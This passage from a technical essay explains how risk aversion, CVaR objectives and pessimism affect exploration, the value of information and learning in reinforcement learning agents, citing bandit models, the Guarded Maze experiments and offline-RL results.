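Agents that do not plan ahead can show a milder reluctance to try unfamiliar options. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, simulated an agent that had to use one option for six trials and could then switch to an untried one. The familiar option soon stopped giving rewards. A risk-neutral agent switched on trial 10. Agents with α of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13, because they were less certain about the untried option than about the familiar one. Risk aversion therefore delayed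 the switch slightly but did not prevent it. Gagne and Dayan also fitted the model to 792 people in a two-stage choice task, and it described about 40 per cent of them better than a risk-neutral model did. Risk aversion accounted for some behaviour that had looked like slow learning or a habit of repeating choices under the risk-neutral model.

### How risk aversion can raise the price of a forecast

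In the bandit, a more risk-averse agent would never pay more for the answer than a less risk-averse one if both would otherwise keep pulling the known arm. If both would otherwise try the unknown arm, the more risk-averse agent may pay more. When T is at least 2, the answer spares such agents a possible loss of 1, which is worth 0.5 to a risk-neutral agent and 0.625 to one with α = 0.8. The effect is larger for the delivery robot, whose usual choice may be the dangerous bridge. Suppose a forecaster can tell the robot each morning whether the bridge is icy. With the forecast, the robot crosses the bridge on nine days in ten for a reward of 10 and takes the road on the tenth for 3. A fixed fee lowers every return, and therefore the CVaR, by the same amount, so the most the robot would pay is the difference between its CVaR with the forecast and its CVaR without it.

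| α | Route without the forecast | CVaR without it | CVaR with it | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bridge | 5 | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | bridge | 3.75 | 9.13 | 5.38 |
| 0.5 | road | 3 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | road | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | road | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The forecast's value to the robot peaks at about 6.0 near α = 0.71, where the robot is indifferent between the two routes. Above that α, the robot would cross the bridge without a forecast, so it uses the forecast to avoid slips, which weigh more as α falls. Below it, the robot would otherwise take the road, and the forecast lets it collect the bridge's reward on clear days, which weigh less as α falls. Any robot with α between about 0.26 and 1 values the forecast more than the risk-neutral robot does.

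Abbas, Bakır and colleagues (2013) proved results that follow the same pattern for expected-utility maximisers in *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information*. They compared two decision makers who can accept or reject an uncertain investment. If both would reject it without further information, the more risk-averse one values information less. If both would accept it, the more risk-averse one places a higher value on perfect information, which means learning exactly what the investment will yield, but either one may place a higher value on partial information, such as learning that the yield lies in a certain range. *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* similarly shows that, for projects with no expected profit, a risk-neutral decision maker will pay at least as much for perfect information as a risk-averse one.

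Risk aversion does not necessarily make a patient want more medical testing, even though a test reduces uncertainty. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues note that economists have known this since the 1970s. A test may be valuable to a patient because it could prevent an unnecessary treatment or because it could reveal a necessary one, and risk aversion may affect the value of each differently.

The usual argument about risk-averse agents is sound when they avoid the risky option by default, like the investors in Abbas and colleagues' terms who would reject an investment. It does not apply to an agent whose current policy already exposes it to danger, because that agent has more reason to investigate as it becomes more risk-averse.

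Pessimism about the model can raise the value of information much further. Suppose a parcel worth 1 lies behind one of two doors, and the robot has two plausible models. One gives a 90 per cent chance that the parcel is behind the left door, and the other gives 10 per cent. Under either model alone, the robot would open the likelier door and expect 0.9, so learning where the parcel is would be worth 0.1. A pessimistic robot judges each door by the less favourable model and expects only 0.1 from either, so the same information is worth 0.9 to it. If it may choose a door by tossing a coin, it expects 0.5 under both models, and the information is worth 0.5. Iskandar (2026) shows in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that, in general, such an agent can value information more than it would under any one of its plausible models, and that perfect information never has a negative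 value for it.

### A bandit that the more cautious agent explores longer

Novák and Willems (2018), in *A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion*, found that greater risk aversion can even increase costly exploration. Godfrey Keller, whose earlier bandit model they extended, joined them as an author of the published version. In the model, the known arm pays a lump sum s at random moments, on average once per unit of time. The unknown arm may be a good one, which pays h at an average rate of λ, or a bad one, which never pays. While the agent pulls it without result, the probability p that the arm is good sinks, and at some cutoff p* the agent gives up. For an agent with discount rate r and a utility u for each payment,

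$$p^{*}=\frac{(r/\lambda)\,u(s)}{(r/\lambda+1)\,\bigl(\lambda u(h)-u(s)\bigr)+(r/\lambda)\,u(s)}$$

A lower cutoff means more exploration. With s = 4, h = 1, λ = 5 and r = 1, the known arm makes large payments rarely, while a good unknown arm makes small payments often. A risk-neutral agent stops trying the unknown arm when p falls to 0.4. An agent with a square-root utility continues until p falls to 0.1, because it values a payment of 4 only twice as much as a payment of 1.

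The order reverses when the unknown arm makes the large payments. With s = 1, h = 4, λ = 1 and r = 0.2, the risk-neutral agent keeps trying the unknown arm until p falls to about 0.05, while the square-root agent stops at 0.14. Novák and Willems prove that the more risk-averse agent has the lower cutoff whenever h < s and the higher cutoff whenever h > s. Chancelier, De Lara and De Palma concluded in 2009 that more risk-averse agents always lean towards the safe arm, but according to Novák and Willems, the 2009 paper's assumptions cover only the case where h > s.

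Novák and Willems emphasize that an agent soon learns whether an arm that pays often is good, and that a risk-averse agent benefits from resolving this uncertainty. They also note that a concave utility favours frequent small payments over rare large ones, and the formula suggests that this preference accounts for much of the extra exploration. Utility enters the formula only through the ratio u(h)/u(s), so risk aversion acts like a change in the relative size of the two payments. In the first example, the square-root agent would pull the unknown arm for its immediate payoff alone at any p above 0.4, while the risk-neutral agent would need p above 0.8. The risk-averse agent therefore does some of its extra exploration for the immediate payoff rather than for information, though it still learns about the arm.

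The result applies to agents whose designers pass each reward through a concave utility function. Because the utility acts on single payments and not on the total return, the theorem does not carry over to CVaR. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that more risk aversion always means less exploration. Novák and Willems also warn that observers may wrongly conclude that an agent willing to pull the risky arm does not mind risk.

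### When a CVaR agent refuses free information

Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise an expected utility, and CVaR is not an expected utility. An agent that maximises CVaR can do worse, by its own measure, after receiving free and accurate information.

Suppose a safe act yields a reward of 4. A risky act yields 12 in state G, and either 0 or 10 with equal chance in state B. The two states are equally likely, and the agent maximizes CVaR with α = 0.5. If it doesn't know the state, the worst half of the risky act's outcomes are the 0 and the 10, so the CVaR is their average, 5. The agent therefore chooses the risky act over the safe one.

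If the agent learns the state before it chooses, and then applies CVaR again to the remaining outcomes, it takes the risky act in G and gets 12. In B, the worst half of the risky act's outcomes is 0, so it plays safe and gets 4. Before it learns the state, the agent therefore faces an even chance of 12 or 4, which has a CVaR of 4. It would pay up to 1 not to be told the state. Being told also lowers its average return from 8.5 to 8.

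Wakker (1988) proved in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that every agent that violates independence will sometimes decline free information. Independence is the condition that adding the same possible outcome to two gambles should not change which one the agent prefers. The agent here prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10, but its preference reverses when each option becomes half of a larger gamble whose other half pays 12. If it hears that the state is B, it will take the sure 4. It knows beforehand that this will leave it with the larger gamble it likes less, so it would rather not hear. The same construction works for any violation of independence, so, as Wakker notes, an agent that never declines free information must satisfy the condition.

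Under the theory of rational risk aversion defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak, an agent can also refuse information, even if it does not disregard good outcomes completely as CVaR does. The agent scores an act by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by r(x), where x is the chance of getting at least that improvement and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. CVaR is the special case r(x) = max(0, 1 − (1 − x)/α). With the smoother function r(x) = x², the risky act scores 0.75² × 10 + 0.5² × 2 = 6.125 for an uninformed agent. If told that the state is B, this agent also chooses the safe act, because the risky act then scores only 2.5. Its score for being told is therefore 4 + 0.5² × 8 = 6, which is less than 6.125, so it too would rather not know.

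*Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak, 2010) explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence, meaning evidence that leads an agent to choose an act that turns out worse than the one it would otherwise have chosen. In the example, news of state B is misleading in the half of cases where the risky act would have yielded 10. The possible gains from evidence always make up for this risk for an expected-utility maximiser, but they may not for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

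Buchak suggests that evidence an agent has good practical reason to avoid might still be worth having for the sake of knowledge. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that even an agent that cares only about the accuracy of its beliefs need not always gather evidence. Evidence can move a belief away from the truth as well as towards it, so an agent that is risk-averse, in Buchak's sense, about how accurate its beliefs will be may do better by its own standard if it avoids the evidence. If they are right, an agent trained for knowledge alone could still avoid evidence if its objective were risk-averse.

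The trouble comes from partial information. Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, proved that an agent never refuses perfect information if its preferences satisfy a weak dominance condition, which requires that an act that does at least as well as another in every state rank at least as high overall. CVaR satisfies this condition. If the message revealed the exact payoff of the risky act as well as the state, the agent would get 12 in state G, and 10 or 4 with equal chance in state B. The CVaR would be 7, so full information is worth 2 to the agent, although learning the state alone is worth −1. A reinforcement learning agent nearly always gets partial information, so Schlee's result rarely applies to it.

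An agent that declines to hear the state also still learns it after acting. It takes the risky act and learns from the payoff which state it was in and, in B, which of the two possible payoffs it drew. The informed agent plays safe in B, so it never sees what payoff the risky act would have given there. If the problem came up repeatedly and the probabilities of the two payoffs in B were unknown, the agent that declined the messages would gather more data about the risky act.

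### Commitment to a plan

The agent refuses the message because it would apply CVaR afresh after hearing it. If it could commit beforehand to taking the risky act in both states, it could listen and still have a CVaR of 5, so it would lose nothing, though in this case it would gain nothing either. Schlee reports a similar objection by the economist Mark Machina, who says Wakker's argument assumes that the agent's later preferences ignore what might have happened but did not. Wakker accepts that the agent might like to fix its later choice in advance, but replies that it has no way to do so. Campbell-Moore and Salow agree that an agent that keeps to its plans never has to refuse evidence, but call this a somewhat trivial vindication of looking at evidence.

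The conflict between plan and later choice, which economists call time inconsistency, arises even when the agent is offered no information. Gagne and Dayan describe an agent with α = 0.1 whose first action pays 2 with 90 per cent probability and otherwise leads to a second choice. The second choice is between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with 90 per cent probability and −2 with 10 per cent. At the start, the worst tenth of cases are those in which the agent reaches the second choice. Planning to gamble therefore gives a CVaR of 0.7, and planning to take the 0 gives a CVaR of 0, so the agent plans to gamble. But when it reaches the second choice and applies α = 0.1 again, the gamble's CVaR is −2, so it takes the 0.

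An agent can keep to its plan by changing α as it goes. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the plan already counts every case in which the second choice comes up, so when the agent reaches that choice, it should weigh those cases equally, with α = 1. Likewise, the agent deciding between 4 and the risky act should become risk-neutral in state B, and will then prefer the risky act because it averages 5. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) gives a more general method, which takes a policy that no other policy uniformly improves on and constructs a risk measure for each later state so that the agent has no reason to abandon the policy.

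Many learning algorithms do not make this correction. Gagne and Dayan modelled people as applying the same α at every stage, which is the time-inconsistent form of CVaR. They followed recent work in distributional reinforcement learning, in which agents learn the whole distribution of returns. Such an agent may avoid information because, judged by its own plan, it would use that information badly.

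Nested CVaR, the step-by-step version in the mouse model, makes the agent's plans consistent but does not remove its aversion to information. An uninformed agent faces a single draw from the risky act, which has a CVaR of 5. If the agent will learn the state before acting, it faces a draw of the state followed by a choice, which nested CVaR values at only 4. The agent now agrees in advance that it should choose the safe act in state B, but it still prefers not to learn the state. Applying CVaR at every step can also make the agent extremely cautious. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, an agent with nested CVaR and α = 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5.

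## What CVaR training discards and when it increases exploration

The agents that decline information in the examples above plan ahead and work out what a trial is worth. Most agents trained on CVaR do not plan this way. They run some episodes, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy according to the returns, so how much they explore depends on how each adjustment changes the policy. The standard algorithm uses only the few episodes with the lowest returns, which stops learning altogether in some tasks. But a milder version of this method has made agents explore more than risk-neutral training does.

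### How the CVaR policy gradient works

A policy gradient is a training method that makes actions more or less likely according to the returns that followed them. Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor published a version for CVaR in 2015, and later algorithms mostly build on it. The agent first runs a batch of N episodes with its current policy. The algorithm sorts them by return and finds the threshold $\hat q$, the highest return among the worst αN episodes. It then drops every episode above the threshold and changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

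$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le \hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode i, and the sum over t is the direction that would make that episode's actions more likely.

Because no remaining return exceeds the threshold, the factor $R_i-\hat q$ is never positive. Each remaining episode therefore makes its own actions less likely, or has no effect if its return equals the threshold. An action becomes more likely only indirectly, when others become less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one.

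Suppose the delivery robot, with α = 0.2, spends ten days on the bridge and ten on the road, and slips once. Its four worst returns are one −40 and three 3s, so the threshold is 3. The slip has a factor of −43, and the road days have a factor of zero. The nine smooth crossings, worth 10 each, are above the threshold and contribute nothing. The slip alone therefore determines the update, which makes the robot less likely to take the bridge. That is the right correction for this robot, and because it has only one other route, it ends up on the road.

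At α = 0.05, each policy update uses only the worst 20 episodes in a batch of 400. The other 380 only help locate the threshold, and the update would be the same if their returns were all higher. To base each update on 400 episodes, the agent would have to run 8,000. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same effective sample size, the tail fraction times the number of samples, for algorithms that use CVaR as a limit on costs.

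### A safe route that training never learns

Wasted episodes slow learning and can also make it fail. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this failure "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a task named the Guarded Maze. The agent starts at a random point in the lower left of a small maze and earns 16 points if it reaches a goal. It loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and takes away a random number of points, averaging 32. A longer route avoids the guard.

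The toll averages 6.4 points over all crossings, guarded or not. The detour's extra steps lose the agent more than that, so the short route has the higher average return. But Greenberg and colleagues draw the tolls from an exponential distribution, and the toll averages about 76 points in the worst 5 per cent of crossings. An agent with α = 0.05 should therefore take the long route.

The agent trained with the risk-neutral policy gradient learned the short route, with a mean return of 4 and a CVaR of −63. The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient learned neither route. It avoided the guard but never reached the goal, and its mean return and CVaR were both −32. Measured by CVaR, the objective it was trained on, this was better than the short route but much worse than the long one. An agent trained with an improved algorithm from the same paper learned the long route, with a mean return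 of 2 and a CVaR of −7.

The agent often took the long route during training, but those episodes never influenced the policy because none fell among the worst 5 per cent. At the start, about 70 per cent of episodes reached the goal by the short route and about 10 per cent by the long one. As the tolls made the short route less likely, the long route's share rose to as much as 50 per cent around the fifteenth batch.

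This is harder in the robot's maze because the short route has many alternatives. The road is the only alternative to the bridge, but when the algorithm makes the short route through the maze less likely, it makes every other behaviour more likely, including wandering and incurring step penalties until the episode ends. By the thirtieth batch, as many as 90 per cent of episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal.

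McCarthy and colleagues attributed a similar failure in their maze to too little exploration. In the Guarded Maze, the agent completed the long route hundreds of times, but the algorithm discarded the results. An observer who saw only the final behaviour could easily mistake this failure for a lack of exploration.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the algorithm cannot distinguish high returns caused by luck from those caused by good actions. Discarding lucky episodes is reasonable for a risk-averse agent, since it can't rely on the same luck next time. But early in training, when the policy is still close to random, some of the high returns probably come from better actions, and the algorithm discards those too.

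### Why the gradient can vanish

Suppose the agent in the maze fails to reach the goal in a quarter of its episodes and never meets the guard in those episodes. In a batch of 400, about 100 episodes then have a return of exactly −32. If the agent rarely meets the guard in the other episodes, the 20 worst episodes all come from this group, and the threshold is −32. The factor $R_i-\hat q$ is zero for every episode at the threshold, and the algorithm drops every episode above it, so the gradient is zero and the policy does not change. The next batch comes from the same policy, so its gradient is likely to be zero too.

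Greenberg and colleagues call such a run of identical worst returns a tail barrier. A policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its returns are all equal, and the trouble begins when β is larger than α. To escape, a batch has to contain so few of the worst returns that the threshold rises above the barrier. In the example, that means roughly 20 or fewer failures when the expected number is 100. They prove that the probability of this happening at least once in n updates is at most

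$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With n = 10<sup>6</sup>, α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, this is below 10<sup>−7</sup>, so a million further updates would almost certainly change nothing. Larger batches make a change even less likely, because the share of failures in a batch tends to be closer to its expected value.

The standard CVaR agent reached this state in the maze after about ten batches. Its policy changed little afterwards, mostly through momentum, a feature of the training software that carries part of earlier updates forward. Momentum did not get the agent out of this state, perhaps because those earlier updates had led it there.

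The theorem requires returns that repeat exactly, and earlier analyses of the algorithm ruled this out by assuming continuous rewards. With continuous returns, the gradient need not vanish, and the agent can keep learning to avoid its worst outcomes. It still doesn't learn directly from its successes, but in some tasks avoiding the worst outcomes is enough. For example, an agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient slowly learned to balance a pendulum away from a region with random rewards.

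The problem also occurs in distributional reinforcement learning. When Greenberg and colleagues trained a distributional agent to choose actions by CVaR, it scored −32 in both the mean and CVaR, the same as the policy gradient agent. A risk-neutral distributional agent learned the short route.

### Gradual risk aversion and harder conditions

A return depends on both the conditions the agent meets, such as whether a guard is present, and how the agent acts. A risk-averse agent needs to learn how to act in bad conditions, but many of the worst returns in a batch are low because the agent acted badly. CeSoR, the improved algorithm of Greenberg and colleagues, makes two changes to training to separate these causes.

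It introduces risk aversion gradually. Training starts with α = 1, which uses every episode, and α then falls linearly to its target over the first 80 per cent of updates. In the maze, where training lasts 250 updates, α is still about 0.4 at the halfway point. A tail barrier cannot stop learning at the start, because α = 1 covers the whole distribution of returns and no barrier is wider than that.

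CeSoR also learns which environment settings lead to low returns and samples them more often. In the maze, this means more frequent guards and higher tolls. A correction factor accounts for how much more often each setting appears than it naturally would, and a fifth of every batch still comes from the original settings.

In the maze, neither change worked alone. With harder conditions but no gradual schedule, training still discarded the agent's successes on the long route. With the schedule alone, training did include those successes, but the short route looked better while α was high, and the agent settled on it. By the time α was low enough to favour the long route, the agent no longer took it and so could not learn it. In this case, the nearly risk-neutral phase of training narrowed the agent's experience. Starting from a fully trained risk-neutral policy caused the same problem.

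In a driving simulation with α = 0.01, an agent had to follow an erratic car without hitting it. The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than even the risk-neutral agent. The agent trained with CeSoR had a 28 per cent lower CVaR cost than these baselines, kept a safer distance and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had.

The third test was a simulated computer service in which the agent rented servers to handle requests and a rare surge doubled the load. The standard CVaR agent ran eight servers at all times. CeSoR's agent usually ran five and added more during a surge, which lowered the CVaR cost by 17 per cent and the average cost by 33 per cent relative to the standard CVaR agent. Each server handles about one request a second and a surge brings about six, so eight servers rarely fall behind, and an agent that always runs eight gathers little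 evidence about how fewer would cope.

CeSoR gives an agent with a cautious objective more experience of danger than it would normally get. But it requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere. It also stops adding information about a danger once the agent avoids it. After the maze agent learned the long route, the guard no longer affected its returns, and the sampler drifted back to the original settings.

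### Learning from every episode

Other repairs change how the algorithm uses its data and leave the environment unchanged. Mead and colleagues keep all episodes but cap the high returns, much like the capped reward that made the delivery robot maximise CVaR. They prove that maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR if the cap equals the α-quantile of returns under the policy with the best CVaR. In the Guarded Maze, any cap above −32 would make an episode on the long route score higher than a failure, so successful episodes would affect the policy. The correct cap is not known beforehand, so the algorithm estimates it from recent batches, with a minimum slightly above the return from doing nothing.

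Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that caution often matters only in some states. A driver on an empty road can behave in the same way whether or not they dislike risk. Their agent therefore has two policies, a risk-neutral one $\pi^{n}$ and an adjustable one $\pi'$, and in each state s it mixes them with a learned weight w(s):

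$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+(1-w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s)$$

The CVaR gradient trains the adjustable policy and the weight. In most of the tasks, the risk-neutral policy learns from a stored record of every episode, including those the CVaR gradient ignores. The risk-neutral policy also leads the agent to higher returns, which makes the worst episodes less likely to be identical.

Luo and colleagues tested this in a smaller version of the maze, where crossing one square gave a very noisy reward. The agent mixed an adjustable policy with the best risk-neutral policy, which it was given in advance. It learned to use the adjustable policy mainly near the start, where the safe and short routes split, and the risk-neutral policy further along. Training with the plain CVaR gradient produced no reasonable policy. In two simulated walking tasks, a four-legged robot and a two-legged "cheetah"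 could move in either direction, one of which led to noisy rewards. Both stayed close to where they started when trained with the plain gradient, but moved away from the noisy rewards when trained with the mixture. The method suits tasks in which cautious and risk-neutral agents would mostly act alike, and Luo and colleagues leave open how to handle other tasks.

CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) therefore adds a second gradient that raises these quantiles. Both gradients have the same goal, but they use data differently. The second can improve a quantile one step at a time, using a learned function that predicts the quantiles of future returns from each state. Every step of every episode can train that function, and good episodes can also influence the policy.

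Luo and Delage compared the methods in three tasks, with ten training runs each and only 20 episodes per update. In the maze, the plain CVaR gradient failed again. Return capping reached high returns but did not find the safe route in every run, even though it was given the correct cap. The quantile method found the route quickly and reliably. In a lunar landing task with noisy rewards on the right-hand side, only the quantile method came close to always landing on the left, and the mixture policy did little better than the plain gradient. The tasks are small, and Luo and Delage modified them to make cautious behaviour easy to recognise. They have no proof that the quantile-improving part of the method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

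Researchers still regard blindness to success as a problem to solve for each new kind of task. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) addresses it for decisions about when to stop, such as when to exercise a financial option. The method lowers α gradually from 1, as CeSoR does, and also uses the reward the agent would have received at every other stopping time. Those rewards can be calculated because the price of the underlying asset does not depend on when the agent stops. The agent can therefore learn about choices it did not make, which removes the cause of the hot stove effect.

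### When risk aversion makes the policy more varied

All these repairs treat the neglect of good episodes as a defect, but paying somewhat more attention to bad ones can be an advantage. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, trained agents with a milder form of risk aversion. Their algorithm ranks the episodes in a batch from worst to best, and if p is the fraction of episodes at or below a given one, that episode's weight is the slope at p of the function

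$$w(p)=\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\eta\bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At η = 0 every episode has a weight of 1, which is ordinary risk-neutral training. A positive η gives bad episodes more weight. Markowitz and colleagues call this "pessimistic", but it responds to low returns, not to a lack of data.

They tested it in six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding obstacles. Each collision or other adverse event reduced the reward. With η = 0.5, the agents earned more total reward with fewer adverse events than two standard risk-neutral algorithms in five of the six tasks, and with η = 0.25 they did so in the sixth. When the agents instead had to keep adverse events within a fixed limit, the risk-averse agents earned more reward than those trained with any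 other method in all six tasks.

The longer version of *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) also gives average test rewards for three of the tasks, after deductions for adverse events:

| Task | Risk-neutral (η = 0) | Risk-averse (η = 0.5) | Risk-seeking (η = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 15.6 | 17.9 | 11.0 |
| Press buttons | 11.5 | 16.7 | 8.7 |
| Push a box | 4.1 | 9.3 | 3.2 |

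The risk-neutral agents must have stopped short of the best policy they could have learned, because otherwise no other agent could have had a higher average reward. The risk-seeking agents did worse than the risk-averse ones even on the risk-seeking measure, scoring 5.2 against 11.8 in the box task. The risk-averse weighting therefore helped by changing the course of training, and it would have been useful even to a designer who cared only about average reward.

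Markowitz and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to exploration. The risk-averse agents kept a higher policy entropy, which measures how varied an agent's choices are in the same situation. Each robot draws its control signals from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training adjusts both. For an action a, the gradient for σ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}-1\right)A$$

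where A is the advantage, or how much better things went after the action than the agent had expected. About 68 per cent of actions lie within one standard deviation of the mean, where the bracket is negative. If such an action goes well, A is positive and σ shrinks, so the agent repeats itself more closely. If it goes badly, σ grows and the agent tries a wider range of actions. Giving more weight to bad episodes gives more weight to negative advantages, which slows the loss of variety or even reverses it.

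The early batches in the Guarded Maze are consistent with this. The CVaR gradient penalised the short route, which the agent usually took, and the share of episodes on the long route rose from 10 to as much as 50 per cent. The risk-averse objective gave the agent more experience of an unfamiliar option before the gradient vanished.

Work on language models also supports the mechanism. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that pieces of text with positive advantages are the main cause of falling entropy during training. *RiskPO* (2025) reports that a risk-averse objective reduces this fall in entropy.

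However, higher entropy does not show that an agent has broader experience. A robot may vary its steering at every step and still stay in one corner of the room. When Markowitz and colleagues accounted for the limits on the robots' controls, entropy could be higher or lower with greater risk aversion. A competing algorithm, FOCOPS, had higher entropy than theirs but earned less reward, so they conclude that exploration alone cannot explain their algorithm's performance. They suggest that the weighting also keeps training focused on whatever the agent currently does worst. Two studies of language models also warn against treating entropy as a measure of useful exploration. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) finds that performance can stall while entropy stays high, and *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues that it matters where the variety occurs.

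The Safety Gym results are therefore good evidence against the claim that a risk-averse objective always makes behaviour less varied. They are weaker evidence about knowledge, because entropy, reward and cost do not measure how well an agent can predict the results of its actions. Markowitz and colleagues call for more experiments with discrete actions, such as the choice between a bridge and a road.

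### A mild distortion and a hard cutoff

CVaR can also be written as a weighting of episodes by rank, so the two approaches are easy to compare. At α = 0.05, CVaR gives the worst 5 per cent of episodes a weight of 20 and the rest a weight of zero. The other approach, at η = 0.5, gives the worst 5 per cent an average weight of about 2.5 and the best 5 per cent about 0.3, so good episodes still count.

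This matters most when there is a tail barrier. If a quarter of the episodes are identical failures, the CVaR gradient at α = 0.05 provides no learning signal. With η = 0.5, the other three quarters keep about 57 per cent of the total weight. Even if 90 per cent of the episodes were failures, the successes would keep nearly 4 per cent.

The algorithm of Markowitz and colleagues also scores each action by its advantage, so an action that turns out better than expected can become more likely even in an episode that ends badly. The basic CVaR gradient compares the return of the whole episode with the threshold, so it can only make the actions of a bad episode less likely, including any sensible ones.

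The milder weighting stops helping when η is too high. Markowitz and colleagues varied η in one of the button tasks and found similar rewards over a broad range around 0.5. Costs fell as η increased, until the agent began to ignore good outcomes too much. At η = 2, the best 5 per cent of episodes would have an average weight of only 0.003, which is close to discarding them as a cutoff would. Whether a study finds that "risk aversion" helps or harms exploration may therefore depend on how steeply the weights fall, even when the algorithms are otherwise alike.

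### What a world model could learn from the ignored episodes

An episode that has no effect on the policy can still train another part of the agent, such as a world model. A success on the long route is as informative to that model as a large toll. In the first batch of the Guarded Maze, about 280 of the 400 episodes reached the goal by the short route and about 40 by the long one. A model could use the 280 crossings to estimate how often the guard is present to within about 5 percentage points, and the 40 successes to learn that the long route leads to the goal. An agent that planned with this model could have chosen the long route at α = 0.05. The policy trained with the CVaR gradient learned nothing from that route in 250 updates.

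The agent in that experiment had no separate model. Its policy simply mapped its location to the probability of each move, so it learned nothing from what the gradient ignored. Several of the other agents learn from all their episodes. Markowitz and colleagues apply the risk-averse weights only to the policy and train the function that predicts future reward on every episode equally. Luo and colleagues store all their episodes to train their risk-neutral policy, and Luo and Delage use all of theirs to predict quantiles. In these agents, another component can still learn from good outcomes when the policy has a risk-averse objective.

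Whether such learning improves behaviour depends on what the component predicts. The distributional agent learned to predict returns but still failed in the maze. Its predictions assume that it will keep following its current policy. As long as that policy misses the goal more than 5 per cent of the time after every possible first step, each step that avoids the guard has the same CVaR of −32. The predictions can therefore be perfectly accurate and still give the agent no reason to head for the long route. A model that predicts the next location after each move avoids this limitation because it can be used to evaluate a policy the agent has never followed.

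However, a world model can learn only from the episodes that occur, and these change with the policy. If the guard had left the maze for good after the thirtieth batch, few of the agent's later episodes would have shown that the guard was gone, and a model trained on all of them could have kept predicting tolls.

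## What pessimism does to knowledge learned from a fixed dataset

In the Guarded Maze, the agent's policy determined which episodes it saw next. This does not happen in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and does not act in the environment until training is over. Designers often make these agents pessimistic about actions that are rare or absent in the data. Because the agent does not explore during training, pessimism could harm its knowledge only through how it processes the data it already has.

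### Why overestimates last

The learners in the hot stove examples corrected their overestimates because they tried the overrated options again. An offline learner cannot try any option again, so its overestimates and underestimates both persist. It then picks the option with the highest estimate, which is often one it overrates.

Suppose the delivery robot's log covers 1,000 days on the road, each with a reward of 3, and one day on each of ten side tracks. A day on a side track gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal chance, so the true average is 0. The chance that at least one of the ten tracks gave 10 in the log is 99.9 per cent. A robot that picks the route with the best average in the log will therefore almost certainly pick a side track, and will average 0 a day instead of 3.

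Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem spurious correlation, where an irrelevant option looks good in the data by chance. They distinguish it from intrinsic uncertainty, which arises when the data lacks information about the best policy. Pessimism can remove the loss from spurious correlation, but no algorithm can remove intrinsic uncertainty.

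An agent that plans with a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, has the same problem in a worse form. Its training algorithm searches through many policies and settles on one that the model overrates. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this danger is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. The model will rank at least one pair of policies the wrong way round unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or all the policies are equally good in either the model or the environment.

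A pessimistic robot could subtract 20/√n from each route's average, where n is the number of days the log has for that route. The road then scores 2.4, a track that paid 10 scores −10, and a track that paid −10 scores −30. The robot correctly takes the road. But the tracks' true average is 0, so the penalty raises their average squared error from 100 to 500. Pessimism improves the robot's decision while making its estimates less accurate, and the robot loses knowledge only if it doesn't keep the original averages.

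### A penalty subtracted during planning

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backwards from the last step of an episode. At step h, it scores action a in state s as

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat B_h(s,a)-\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

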